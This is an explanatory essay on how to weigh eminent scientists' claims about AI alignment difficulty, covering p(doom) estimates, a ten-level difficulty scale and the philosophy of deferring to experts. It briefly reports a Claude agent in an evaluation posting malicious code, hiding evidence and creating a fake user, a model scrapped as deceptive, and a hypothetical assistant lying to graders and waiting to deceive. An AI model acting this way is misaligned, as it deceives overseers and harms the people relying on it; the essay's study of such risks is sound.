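# How much weight to give eminent scientists' judgments about the difficulty of AI alignment

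## What scientists have said about alignment, and what "hard" means

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The term applies to today's chatbots, but most of the debate is about systems more capable than the people who build and supervise them. Such a system could pursue a slightly wrong goal in ways its supervisors would not notice or could not stop. Alignment difficulty is how much work, time and luck it would take to align such systems.

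Nobody has measured how hard AI alignment is, but eminent scientists have given conflicting judgments about it in lectures, interviews and open letters. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, while LeCun has called such fears ridiculous. Most people who hear these judgments cannot check the reasoning behind them, but still have to decide how much weight to give them. They first need to know what each scientist has claimed, because "alignment is hard" can mean at least five different things.

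### Credence and p(doom)

Many of the statements are percentages that express a credence, which is the probability a person gives to a claim, or how strongly they believe it. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 30% would consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A credence doesn't require a record of past cases, so people can have one about an event that has never happened.

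P(doom) is an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though usage varies. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) restricts it to extinction and objects that the number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Shendruk's example is a September 2026 post in which the head of alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. A few lines later, Shendruk restates this as a chance of over 10% by 2030, which is a much bolder forecast. The slip is easy to make, and it is a reason to ask which event any p(doom) covers and by what date.

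Shendruk is right on the main point that there are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the same complaint about Hinton's figure in September 2026, calling it "not grounded on science" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything specific, and that nobody told of a 10% chance of a crash would get on the bus. His answer is partly fair, since a rough credence can guide action. But the 10% has to be roughly right, because getting on would be sensible if the chance were one in ten million, and the analogy cannot establish the probability.

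### The spread of opinion

Hinton, who also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, worries about a weaker mind supervising a stronger one. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he likened human oversight of a superintelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult, and added that nature has few cases of the less intelligent party in control, as Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’*. He also argued that teaching a system to give answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they had in mind. Three weeks earlier, in Tenerife, he had said that developers should make systems that really care about people, and that "if we don't do that, we're toast". But he questioned whether such a disposition would last in a system able to rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. Kennedy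 (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton sees a "significant chance" of extermination but thinks people could still do plenty to prevent it.

Hinton's risk estimates vary more than his reasons do. Constantin gives his figure as 10% to 20% over the coming decades. On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026, he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate, said that nobody knows how to make a proper one, and thought it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿*. Six weeks later, Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him in the headline as giving a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". The headline doesn't give a time period or define destruction, so the 10% and 1% figures may be estimates of different things. Or Hinton may hold any such number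 loosely, which would fit his remark that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate. Citing a single value as "Hinton's p(doom)" therefore implies more precision than he has offered.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave an interview in October 2026, just after OpenAI had scrapped a model because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. According to a Ukrainian summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell thinks we cannot build a machine that knows precisely what people want. This claim is narrower than The Information's headline, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. He argues that developers have traditionally given a machine an objective and let it work out the actions, which works in a laboratory, where the machine can do little.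 In the open world, this approach runs into the problem of King Midas, who stated his wish exactly and then watched his food and family turn to gold. Russell also asks governments to certify models before release, as they certify airliners, which suggests he thinks some advanced systems could pass.

Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, signed an open letter on 13 October 2026 with Hinton and hundreds of other scientists. According to Constantin, the signatories call for a global organisation to set rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a register of containment failures. Bengio and colleagues explained his concern in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), arguing that a system that learns to achieve goals in the world may develop goals of its own, including self-preservation, and conceal them. He proposes building systems that explain and predict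 without pursuing goals, and using them to check the systems that do pursue goals.

LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that the idea that machines will want to take over projects human nature onto them, and that engineers will make advanced AI safe as they develop it, much as they did with jet engines, which nobody could have made safe before they existed. In August 2025 he called Hinton's wish for AI that cares about people a simplified version of his own proposal, which is to hard-wire a system so that it can only pursue the objectives people give it, within guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy. The two want rather similar machines, but LeCun regards building one as an engineering task, while Hinton doubts that anyone knows how to do it.

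Other optimists give different reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, and that a system prone to misread its instructions would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers can inspect and alter every number inside a neural network and test it as often as they like, which no one can do with a human brain. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

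Scientists outside computer science often talk about something other than alignment. Karen Hallberg, a condensed matter physicist and president of the Pugwash Conferences, which bring scientists together to discuss weapons of mass destruction, called AI a "dual-use" technology in July 2026. According to Dumont (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, she worries that governments will let algorithms into the command and control of nuclear weapons. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith does address alignment. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he picks out the version of the problem with the highest stakes and describes how researchers might solve it technically, though he calls the non-technical side crucial too.

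Paul Christiano is a useful comparison because he mainly researches alignment. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined OpenAI's board, though he speaks in a personal capacity. In Toronto he began with "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems are in control and that anyone wishing to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. He told the audience that the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would consider the end of human self-determination a disaster even if they did not. He told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk for the coming year is "more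 like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

His reason is that training rewards high scores, and systems learn to get them by other means. Field retells his example, which comes from an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, then hid the evidence and set up a fake user to win over the human maintainer. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. *The Problem* (2024), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, is more pessimistic and predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

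### Five claims in one sentence

In its narrowest sense, "alignment is hard" means that developers struggle to make today's models behave. The model OpenAI scrapped and the agent with the fake user are evidence that they do, although people noticed the problem in both cases. Christiano expects developers to make progress on this for the next few generations of models through steady repairs, mainly better graders and fixes for reward hacking, which is earning a high score by cheating on the task.

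Aligning systems more capable than people is a different problem, because the supervisor can no longer tell good work from work that only looks good. Hinton's example of the five-year-old concerns this problem. A developer could have a perfect record of aligning present models and still have no method for aligning more capable ones.

Some people use "hard" to mean that developers must succeed at the first attempt. Engineers ordinarily learn from accidents, and a problem that is easy given ten tries may be very hard given one. If a misaligned system could take control or resist correction, nobody would be able to learn from the first serious failure. Hinton told the Guardian, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

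Alignment can also be hard because companies have to solve it in time, while competing with each other. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) explains why: if a company later slowed down for safety's sake, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He thinks that fixing the security would take months, possibly a year. This kind of difficulty doesn't depend on how hard the science is, because a problem that could be solved in ten years without competition is still too hard for a company that has only one year.

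The broadest claim is that people will struggle to avoid catastrophe overall. They could solve alignment and still suffer a catastrophe through war or deliberate misuse, or fail to solve it and avoid one because nobody builds the dangerous systems or someone shuts them down. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), by Sammy Martin and co-authors, does not count it as an alignment failure when companies knowingly hand decisions to systems that pursue crude targets because their rivals are doing so. The result may still be disastrous, and it can happen however easy alignment is.

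### Grades of difficulty

Martin and co-authors also offer the most detailed scale of technical difficulty. They ask which technique would be enough to align very powerful systems, and they rank ten answers.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special: systems do the common-sense version of what people ask |
| 2 | RLHF, applied diligently across many situations |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: feedback from AI models fills the gaps that human feedback leaves |
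| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods for supervising work that unaided people cannot judge |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that aligned AI research assistants help to improve |
| 6 | Oversight plus interpretability: tools that detect deception in a network's internal processes |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that defeat oversight but that researchers can still contain |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments come too late or are too dangerous |
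| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning, the method behind all current leading models |
| 10 | Nothing: alignment of a superintelligent system is impossible in principle |

Two assumptions separate the levels in the table. The first, which applies above level 3, is that good behaviour in tests is no longer reassuring, because a system that earns perfect marks from human graders has probably learned to model the graders. Martin and co-authors imagine an assistant that always answers truthfully when someone can check. A user asks it whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit, which no human expert can yet determine. The true answer is yes, but the assistant says no because the person grading it would prefer that answer. At level 6, the imagined system would tell the truth about the deficit, since the lie would eventually be discovered, and would wait to deceive people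 until it could win outright. The second assumption, which applies above level 7, is a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability after which lessons from weaker systems no longer apply and developers get a single chance.

In September 2024 the scale's creators wrote that nobody had observed failures of level 4 or above in the wild. That claim has been harder to maintain since the agent covered its tracks on GitHub. But the incident does not establish that the whole problem is at level 4. A failure of that type shows that developers had not applied enough oversight, and more oversight of the same kind might have been enough.

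Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) had used a coarser division into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as RLHF and constitutional AI are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. These roughly match levels 1 to 3, the middle of the scale, and level 10. Anthropic added that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, the good behavior of today's models is weak evidence about which scenario is true, and two scientists can look at the same models and still disagree widely about how hard alignment is.

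### From difficulty to p(doom)

Suppose two scientists agree about the technical problem, each giving a 30% chance that systems more capable than people will be misaligned if developers build them. To reach a p(doom) for 2040, each must also estimate the probability that developers will build such systems by then and the probability that nobody will catch a misaligned one in time. If we assume for simplicity that an uncaught failure means catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe by this route is the product of the three.

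The first scientist thinks there is a 90% chance that such systems will arrive soon and a 70% chance that testing would miss their faults. The second expects the systems much later, giving a 20% chance that they arrive soon, and puts the chance that testing would miss their faults at 10%.

First scientist: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189, about 19%

Second scientist: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%

The first two scientists' p(doom)s differ by a factor of about thirty, even though they agree about how difficult alignment is. A third scientist might think alignment has a 90% chance of failing but see only a 5% chance that anyone builds such systems by 2040. If the third scientist is as pessimistic about detection as the first, their p(doom) is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 3%. That is a sixth of the first scientist's p(doom), although the third scientist is the most pessimistic of the three about alignment.

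Real estimates have the same structure. Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023 that his estimate was around 20%. He started from a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, a better than even chance that AI or people using it would turn it against humanity, and perhaps a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. With the first and third figures at 50%, the second must be about 80% to yield 20%, and it covers human malice as well as misalignment.

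Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) assigns probabilities to six claims about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before. The claims are that advanced planning systems become feasible (65%), that people have strong incentives to build them (80%), that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (40%), that some misaligned systems seek power on a large scale (65%), that these systems disempower humanity (40%), and that this is an existential catastrophe (95%).

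0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Alignment difficulty is the third factor in Carlsmith's estimate. Raising its probability from 40% to 100%, with the other factors unchanged, raises the total from 5% to about 13%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

Christiano told Patel that if nobody slows down, there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and the risk of takeover is significantly more than 10%. If only a superintelligent system could take over, he must put the probability of takeover given superintelligence well above 30% (0.10 ÷ 0.33).

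The factors in this product are not fully independent. People will probably notice a level 2 failure because it is clumsy, whereas a system that fails at level 6 hides the problem. So two scientists who both say 30% may have different failures in mind, with different chances of detection. The product also leaves out every route to disaster other than misalignment. If the second scientist sees a 3% chance of catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons, that scientist's p(doom) rises from 0.6% to about 3.6%, and better alignment would do little about most of that risk.

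### Which claim each speaker makes

| Claim | Hard, or the danger high | Manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Making today's models behave | | Christiano, for the next few generations |
| Aligning systems more capable than people | Hinton, Russell, Christiano, MIRI | LeCun, Belrose and Pope |
| Succeeding at the first attempt | Hinton | Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect small failures to come first |
| Succeeding in time, under competition | Christiano | Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades |
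| Avoiding catastrophe overall | Hinton's and Christiano's percentages, Hallberg | LeCun, Belrose and Pope |

Christiano appears on both sides without contradicting himself, because he can expect the next few models to improve and still fear what follows them. Russell rejects perfect alignment to an objective that someone fixes in advance. He has long argued for machines that stay uncertain about what people want and therefore keep checking with them, so the word "impossible" in the headline does not put him at level 10. Hallberg's concern would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its operators intended. Bengio's signature on the October letter doesn't fit neatly into any row, because people would want to contain a dangerous system whether or not anyone knew how to align it. Carlsmith belongs in the row on more capable systems but in neither column, because he describes how the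 problem might be solved without predicting that it will be.

Some of the disagreements remain after the sorting. LeCun and Russell contradict each other on whether people can write down objectives and guardrails that a very capable machine could safely pursue, and a technical result could in principle show one of them wrong. Christiano's dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is largely about speed and detection. They could agree on a level of the difficulty scale and still disagree about whether to stop work on training algorithms.

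## When another person's opinion is evidence

Someone who hears Hinton say that alignment is hard, and who cannot check his reasons, may still think that a man with a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award probably knows something. Philosophers speak of deference when a person moves a belief towards someone else's because that someone holds it, whatever the arguments. People rarely spell out the case for deferring to eminent scientists about alignment, but it goes roughly like this:

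1. The scientist's eminence shows unusual ability.
2. That ability makes the scientist more reliable than most people on technical questions.
3. How hard alignment will be is a technical question of that kind.
4. The public statement reports the scientist's considered judgment, at the confidence the scientist really has.
5. The listener cannot do better alone.
6. So the listener should move most of the way to the scientist's view.

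The same argument applies to LeCun, who shared Hinton's Turing Award and holds the opposite view. Nobody can move most of the way to both views, so the argument is unsound for at least one of the two men.

### What each premise needs

Prizes and citations are good evidence for premise 1, though they measure past work. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) distinguishes a real expert, who has a large stock of true beliefs in a field and can use them to answer new questions, from a reputational expert, whom people widely believe to be a real one. To infer ability from reputation, a listener needs some reason to think that prize committees reward skill more than luck, timing or good collaborators. Premise 1 is probably the safest of the five for the founders of modern neural networks.

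Premise 2 has to be tested on questions that scientists and other people both answered and that were later settled. In some fields, the scientists would obviously do better. Experimenters look up the half-life of a radioactive material instead of measuring it, as Roussos (2020) points out in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, and they would be foolish not to. But Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly likelier to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. This can't be right about half-lives. It is more plausible for questions where experts get little feedback, and nobody has had any feedback yet on aligning systems more capable than people.

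Premise 3 depends on which kind of difficulty the scientist means. It could be a machine learning question, such as whether a training method will still work on a system cleverer than its graders, or the question of whether companies will solve the problem in time, which is largely about competition and government. Even on the technical question, the listener needs evidence that the skills that won the scientist a prize are relevant to alignment. Without that relevance, the scientist may be engaged in what Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing, where experts pass judgment on questions outside their field. A scientist can also know a debate thoroughly without knowing its answer. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, the ones its researchers most want to answer, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and arguments. Hinton may know the arguments about deceptive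 systems as well as anyone and still have no reliable way to tell what will happen.

For premise 4, it helps to have the whole interview and the scientist's statements on other occasions. Hinton's 10% in September 2026 and the 1% in a headline six weeks later cannot both be his considered credence in the same event. The scientist may also be repeating somebody else's judgment. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, imagines Matilda, an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer without having seen the scans, relying on one sentence from a competent colleague. Matilda may know the diagnosis is true, but Lackey thinks it is improper for her to assert it as an expert because she couldn't answer any questions about it. A physicist who warns about AI because computer scientists he trusts are worried is in Matilda's position. His warning adds little evidence for a listener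 who has already heard theirs.

Premise 5 is easy to satisfy but establishes less than it seems to. Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* describes ignorant Al, who is very likely to be wrong if he works out a question himself and slightly less likely to be wrong if he copies Sue, a second-year student. Sue is Al's best option, but he would still be unjustified in believing what she tells him. Similarly, a scientist can be better than the listener at judging a question without being good enough to follow. The listener also has options besides thinking alone, such as comparing several scientists, asking an alignment specialist or holding no firm view.

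Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises establish that the scientist's opinion is some evidence, but the conclusion is about how much to change one's own opinion in response.

### How far a statement should move a listener

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the distance. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

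new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that aligning systems more capable than people is very hard, and the evidence is that an eminent scientist says so.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is very hard, which is odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Suppose also that the scientist would call it very hard with probability 0.6 if it were and 0.5 if it were not, perhaps because the scientist is gloomy by temperament or thinks it prudent to warn people either way. If the scientist does call it very hard, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and the listener's new odds are 0.43 × 1.2 ≈ 0.51, a probability of about 34%.

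Suppose instead that the scientist's opinion follows the facts more closely, so that the probability of the scientist holding it is 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The ratio is then 4, the new odds are about 1.71, and the listener moves to about 63%, even though this scientist may have said the same words and won the same prizes as the first. If the scientist's own credence is 90%, moving "most of the way" toward it might mean going to 80%, which would take a ratio above 9.

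To estimate the ratio, a listener can ask what the scientist would have said if the facts had been different. A warning is strong evidence only when its absence would have been reassuring. If the second scientist had not called alignment very hard, the listener's credence should have dropped from 30% to about 10%. The same silence from the first scientist should have lowered it only to about 26%.

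However able a scientist is, their opinion cannot have a higher likelihood ratio than their evidence supports. If Anthropic is right that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one for now, even a brilliant scientist would see nearly the same evidence in both and so give nearly the same opinion.

Doubts about the premises also lower the ratio. If a listener gives each of the five premises an independent 80% chance of holding, all five hold with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. In that case, the scientist is the good one above, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If any premise fails, assume the scientist has a 50% chance of calling alignment very hard, whatever the facts.

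If alignment is very hard: 0.33 × 0.8 + 0.67 × 0.5 ≈ 0.60

If it is not: 0.33 × 0.2 + 0.67 × 0.5 ≈ 0.40

The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.5, and the listener's final probability is 39% instead of 63%. These numbers are invented, and it is harsh to treat the opinion as worthless if a premise fails. But five mild doubts together remove most of the opinion's effect on the listener.

### What the press selects

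Most people meet scientists' opinions in the news, and editors prefer striking ones. A newspaper that wants one alarming quotation might call up to ten scientists, one at a time, and print the first who says "very hard". If so, and if each is as good as the second scientist above and formed their view independently, the relevant probability for the reader is the chance that at least one of the ten would say it.

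If alignment is very hard: 1 − 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1.00

If it is not: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The likelihood ratio is about 1.12, so a reader at 30% should move only to about 32%. The newspaper quoted a good scientist accurately, but the quotation gives readers almost no information. An editor who wanted a soothing quotation could find one just as easily.

The ratio falls because the newspaper could choose among people. A reader could still use the ratio of 4 if they had decided beforehand to look up one particular scientist's view and would have seen the answer whatever it was. Editors can also choose among one person's remarks, and Hinton's many interviews give them a wide choice. Goldman notes that a second-hand account in the popular press may leave out most of an expert's supporting argument, which makes it harder for readers to correct for the selection. Satta describes a similar problem in court, where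 a witness may come from the wrong field because no qualified expert was willing to make the claim.

### Adopting the scientist's number

The full Bayesian method requires a likelihood ratio for everything each scientist might say. Nobody has all of these, and Roussos thinks this makes the method a poor guide for real people. The method also requires people to have a prior probability for claims they had never thought about, and makes their final view depend on that uninformed prior. For example, a policymaker's earlier guess about hurricanes would still affect their view after a good forecaster had given a figure, though it seems the guess should no longer matter.

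The usual alternative is to adopt the expert's probability. If a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 40%, so does the listener. This treats the forecaster as calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the things they call 40% likely happen. Weather forecasters make enough forecasts for anyone to check this. A scientist who gives a p(doom) has no such record for human extinction, so a listener who adopts the figure has to assume the scientist is calibrated.

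The rule also fails when experts disagree. Someone who adopts Hinton's figure and then LeCun's ends up agreeing with LeCun only because they heard him last. Roussos concludes that no model of this type can resolve disagreement among experts.

An expert's opinion can still be useful for part of a question. In Roussos's account, the listener adopts the expert's probability for one claim and adjusts their other probabilities to fit. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that systems more capable than people will be misaligned, then adopts a scientist's figure of 60%. The listener also puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the systems are misaligned and 2% if they are not, and the scientist has said nothing to change those figures. The listener's overall probability of catastrophe then rises from 7.4% to 12.8%.

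Before: 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074, about 7%

After: 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.128, about 13%

The listener has deferred to the scientist on a technical question but kept an independent view about detection and politics, where the scientist may know no more than anyone else.

It is also hard to know how to defer to Hinton, because he says that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate. *Deference Done Better* (2021) shows that standard rules of deference fail for modest experts, who are not certain that they deserve deference. It proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to use their opinions instead of one's own for any decision. By that test, a listener might gladly rely on Hinton's opinions to choose a safety team's next experiment, but not to decide whether a government should ban a model.

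### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what listeners should do with their own reasons once an expert has spoken. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, holds that an authority's belief gives the listener "a reason that replaces other reasons the subject has". A driver who accepts the law's authority may still have a reason to hurry, but stops at a red light without weighing that reason against the law. The review of Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a companion condition, that if the authority had believed the opposite, the listener would have had reason to believe the opposite too.

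Raz's argument for replacement, which Lackey quotes, is about error rates. Suppose an adviser makes fewer mistakes than you on some range of questions. If you form your own view first and then give the adviser's some extra weight, you will sometimes overrule the adviser, and in those cases you keep your own higher error rate. You get down to the adviser's rate only if you follow the adviser every time. Zagzebski supports this with experiments on rats. When a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise, rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

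Keren agrees with Zagzebski that belief on authority involves replacement. Someone who installs hidden cameras to watch the babysitter does not trust the babysitter, and in his view someone who insists on checking all the evidence, just in case, does not trust the expert. But he rejects Raz's argument as applied to belief, because a person deciding what to believe can suspend judgment, whereas the investor in Raz's example, who must decide whether to sell some shares, has in effect decided to keep them if he decides nothing.

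If an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a listener is right on 60%, and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 58% of the questions and disagree on 42%.

| Listener's policy | Right | Wrong | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the expert | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Overrule the expert in a quarter of disagreements, chosen at random | 82.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Suspend judgment whenever they disagree | 54% | 4% | 42% |

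Raz is right that the second policy is worse than the first. The third cuts errors from 10% to 4% but means having no view on nearly half the questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to be wrong.

A listener who thinks in probabilities can do better still. The expert is right 93% of the time when the two agree and 86% of the time when they disagree, so the listener should always lean the expert's way, but less confidently after a disagreement. This listener weighs the expert's opinion together with their own reasons and still never overrules the expert. Lackey also argues, without the numbers, that a listener can treat an expert's word as evidence strong enough to outweigh everything else, and so match the success of the rats without setting any reasons aside. A listener who replaced all their own reasons with the expert's opinion would be 90% confident in both cases,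 losing the information that agreement or disagreement provides. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) finds replacement especially troublesome where listener and authority already agree.

Lackey therefore wants people to treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony with all their other evidence, as jurors do with expert witnesses. One of her objections to letting an authority's word replace your other reasons is that the authority might say something outrageous. Zagzebski answers that a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour has stopped being an authority for you. Lackey asks how you would notice that the prescription was absurd without comparing it with what you already know about pills. For alignment, the replacement view has an even more damaging problem when two authorities contradict each other. If each one's word replaces the listener's other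 reasons, the listener has no basis for choosing between them.

Lackey takes a hard case for weighing testimony from John Hardwig: a person who knows nothing about gunshot residue has nothing to weigh against a forensic scientist's testimony and has to trust the scientist blindly. Lackey replies that the person may have plenty of evidence about how reliable the scientist is. This answers Hardwig where such evidence exists, but it does less to address Paulina Sliwa's worry about moral advice, that the listener's bias may also affect the weighing. Someone who works in AI, or who dislikes the companies that build it, can find reasons to give Hinton's or LeCun's judgment as much or as little weight as they like.

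Alignment seems to call for weighing rather than replacement. Replacement requires the listener to have already found one authority with a known advantage, but here the candidates disagree and nobody has measured their error rates. Officials have a further reason to prefer weighing. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, argues that only a weak form of deference suits courts and other settings where people must be able to justify their reliance on experts publicly. Still, Raz's argument is a good reason for caution when a listener who has read two articles is thinking of overruling a specialist on a technical point. There is also a wider debate, over epistemic modesty, about how far anyone should trust their own judgment against other people's.

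### Knowing more and reasoning better

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), a paper on how objective chances, such as a coin's 50% chance of landing heads, should guide belief, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two reasons an expert can be worth following. A database-expert has more information than you, while an analyst-expert is better at judging what a given body of information supports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*, Hall treats chance as an analyst-expert, meaning that the chance of an outcome, given your current information, is the best guide to how strongly you should expect it.

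In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) similarly distinguishes deferring to someone's information from deferring to their judgment, and shows how each can fail. A drunk weather forecaster may have all the data and still draw the wrong conclusion. A sober one may reason perfectly but not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. If the sober forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, you should adopt the probability they would give after hearing about the clouds, rather than 5%. If P′ is the forecaster's probability function and X is your extra information, that probability is P′(rain | X).

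Eminence is mainly evidence of skill as an analyst. A Turing Award suggests that its winner reasons well about neural networks, but it doesn't give them access to unreleased models or a company's internal tests. A junior employee at an AI company may have better information than any laureate outside it. But the employee may be bad at working out what a failed test implies about much stronger systems, in which case it makes sense to get the test results from the employee and have someone else interpret them.

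The distinction also helps with old statements. LeCun made his comparison with jet engines in June 2023. A reader in December 2026 knows of events that he could not have known about, such as the Claude agent's cover-up on GitHub and OpenAI's scrapping of a deceptive model. Someone who trusts LeCun's judgment should ask what he would conclude from those events. He might think that they support him, since people noticed the problem both times, but we can't tell from what he said in 2023.

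Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to a good adviser. If his forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that the forecaster was crazy.

### What a novice can check

In his 2001 paper, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He wrote the paper partly to dispute Hardwig's description of a layperson's reliance on experts as "blind trust".

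**Arguments.** A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but can sometimes see who is doing better in the exchange. If one expert answers every objection and the other never answers any, Goldman takes that as a sign, though an inconclusive one, of greater expertise. For example, Hinton's remark about getting on a bus did not answer Huang's complaint about the 10%. A listener can also ask whether LeCun's jet engine example answers the worry about having only one attempt, since engineers made jet engines safe over many attempts. Goldman warns against reading much into speed and polish, which come with practice in debating. The same caution applies to Lackey's suggestion to choose advisers partly for how clearly they explain things, since some people explain false theories well.

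Another expert's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that this expert might have caught the first one's mistake. Goldman shows that if a guru's disciples believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

Goldman treats degrees and professional accreditation as other experts' testimony that someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. Prizes work in much the same way. All of these are only as reliable as the certifiers' own knowledge. Nobody has yet aligned a system more capable than people, so no committee can certify who knows how to do it.

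**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Novices can often find out about such interests. Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers buy, which is a reason to discount his reassurance. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, such as exaggerating its findings to win funding, because experts with the same bias are less likely to correct one another. Alignment specialists have some incentive to describe their problem as hard and important, just as people who build AI systems have an incentive to call it manageable. The head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the risk of extinction at over 10%, has both incentives, so it is not obvious whether to adjust that estimate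 up or down.

**Track record.** Goldman thinks this may be the best source of the five. He points out that novices can use it because questions only an expert can answer now can become easy for anyone to check later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must have some special way of knowing them, especially when there are so many possible answers that guessing would almost never work. Goldman extends some of this credit to people whom proven experts have trained or vouched for.

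Alignment fits this pattern badly on the most important question. We will only find out whether people can align systems far more capable than themselves when such systems exist, and if the pessimists are right, that will be too late to be useful. But scientists also make smaller claims that can be checked sooner. Christiano, for example, expects developers to get better at making the next few generations of models behave, and within a few years anyone who follows the news will be able to tell whether he was right.

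## Whether alignment lies within a scientist's expertise

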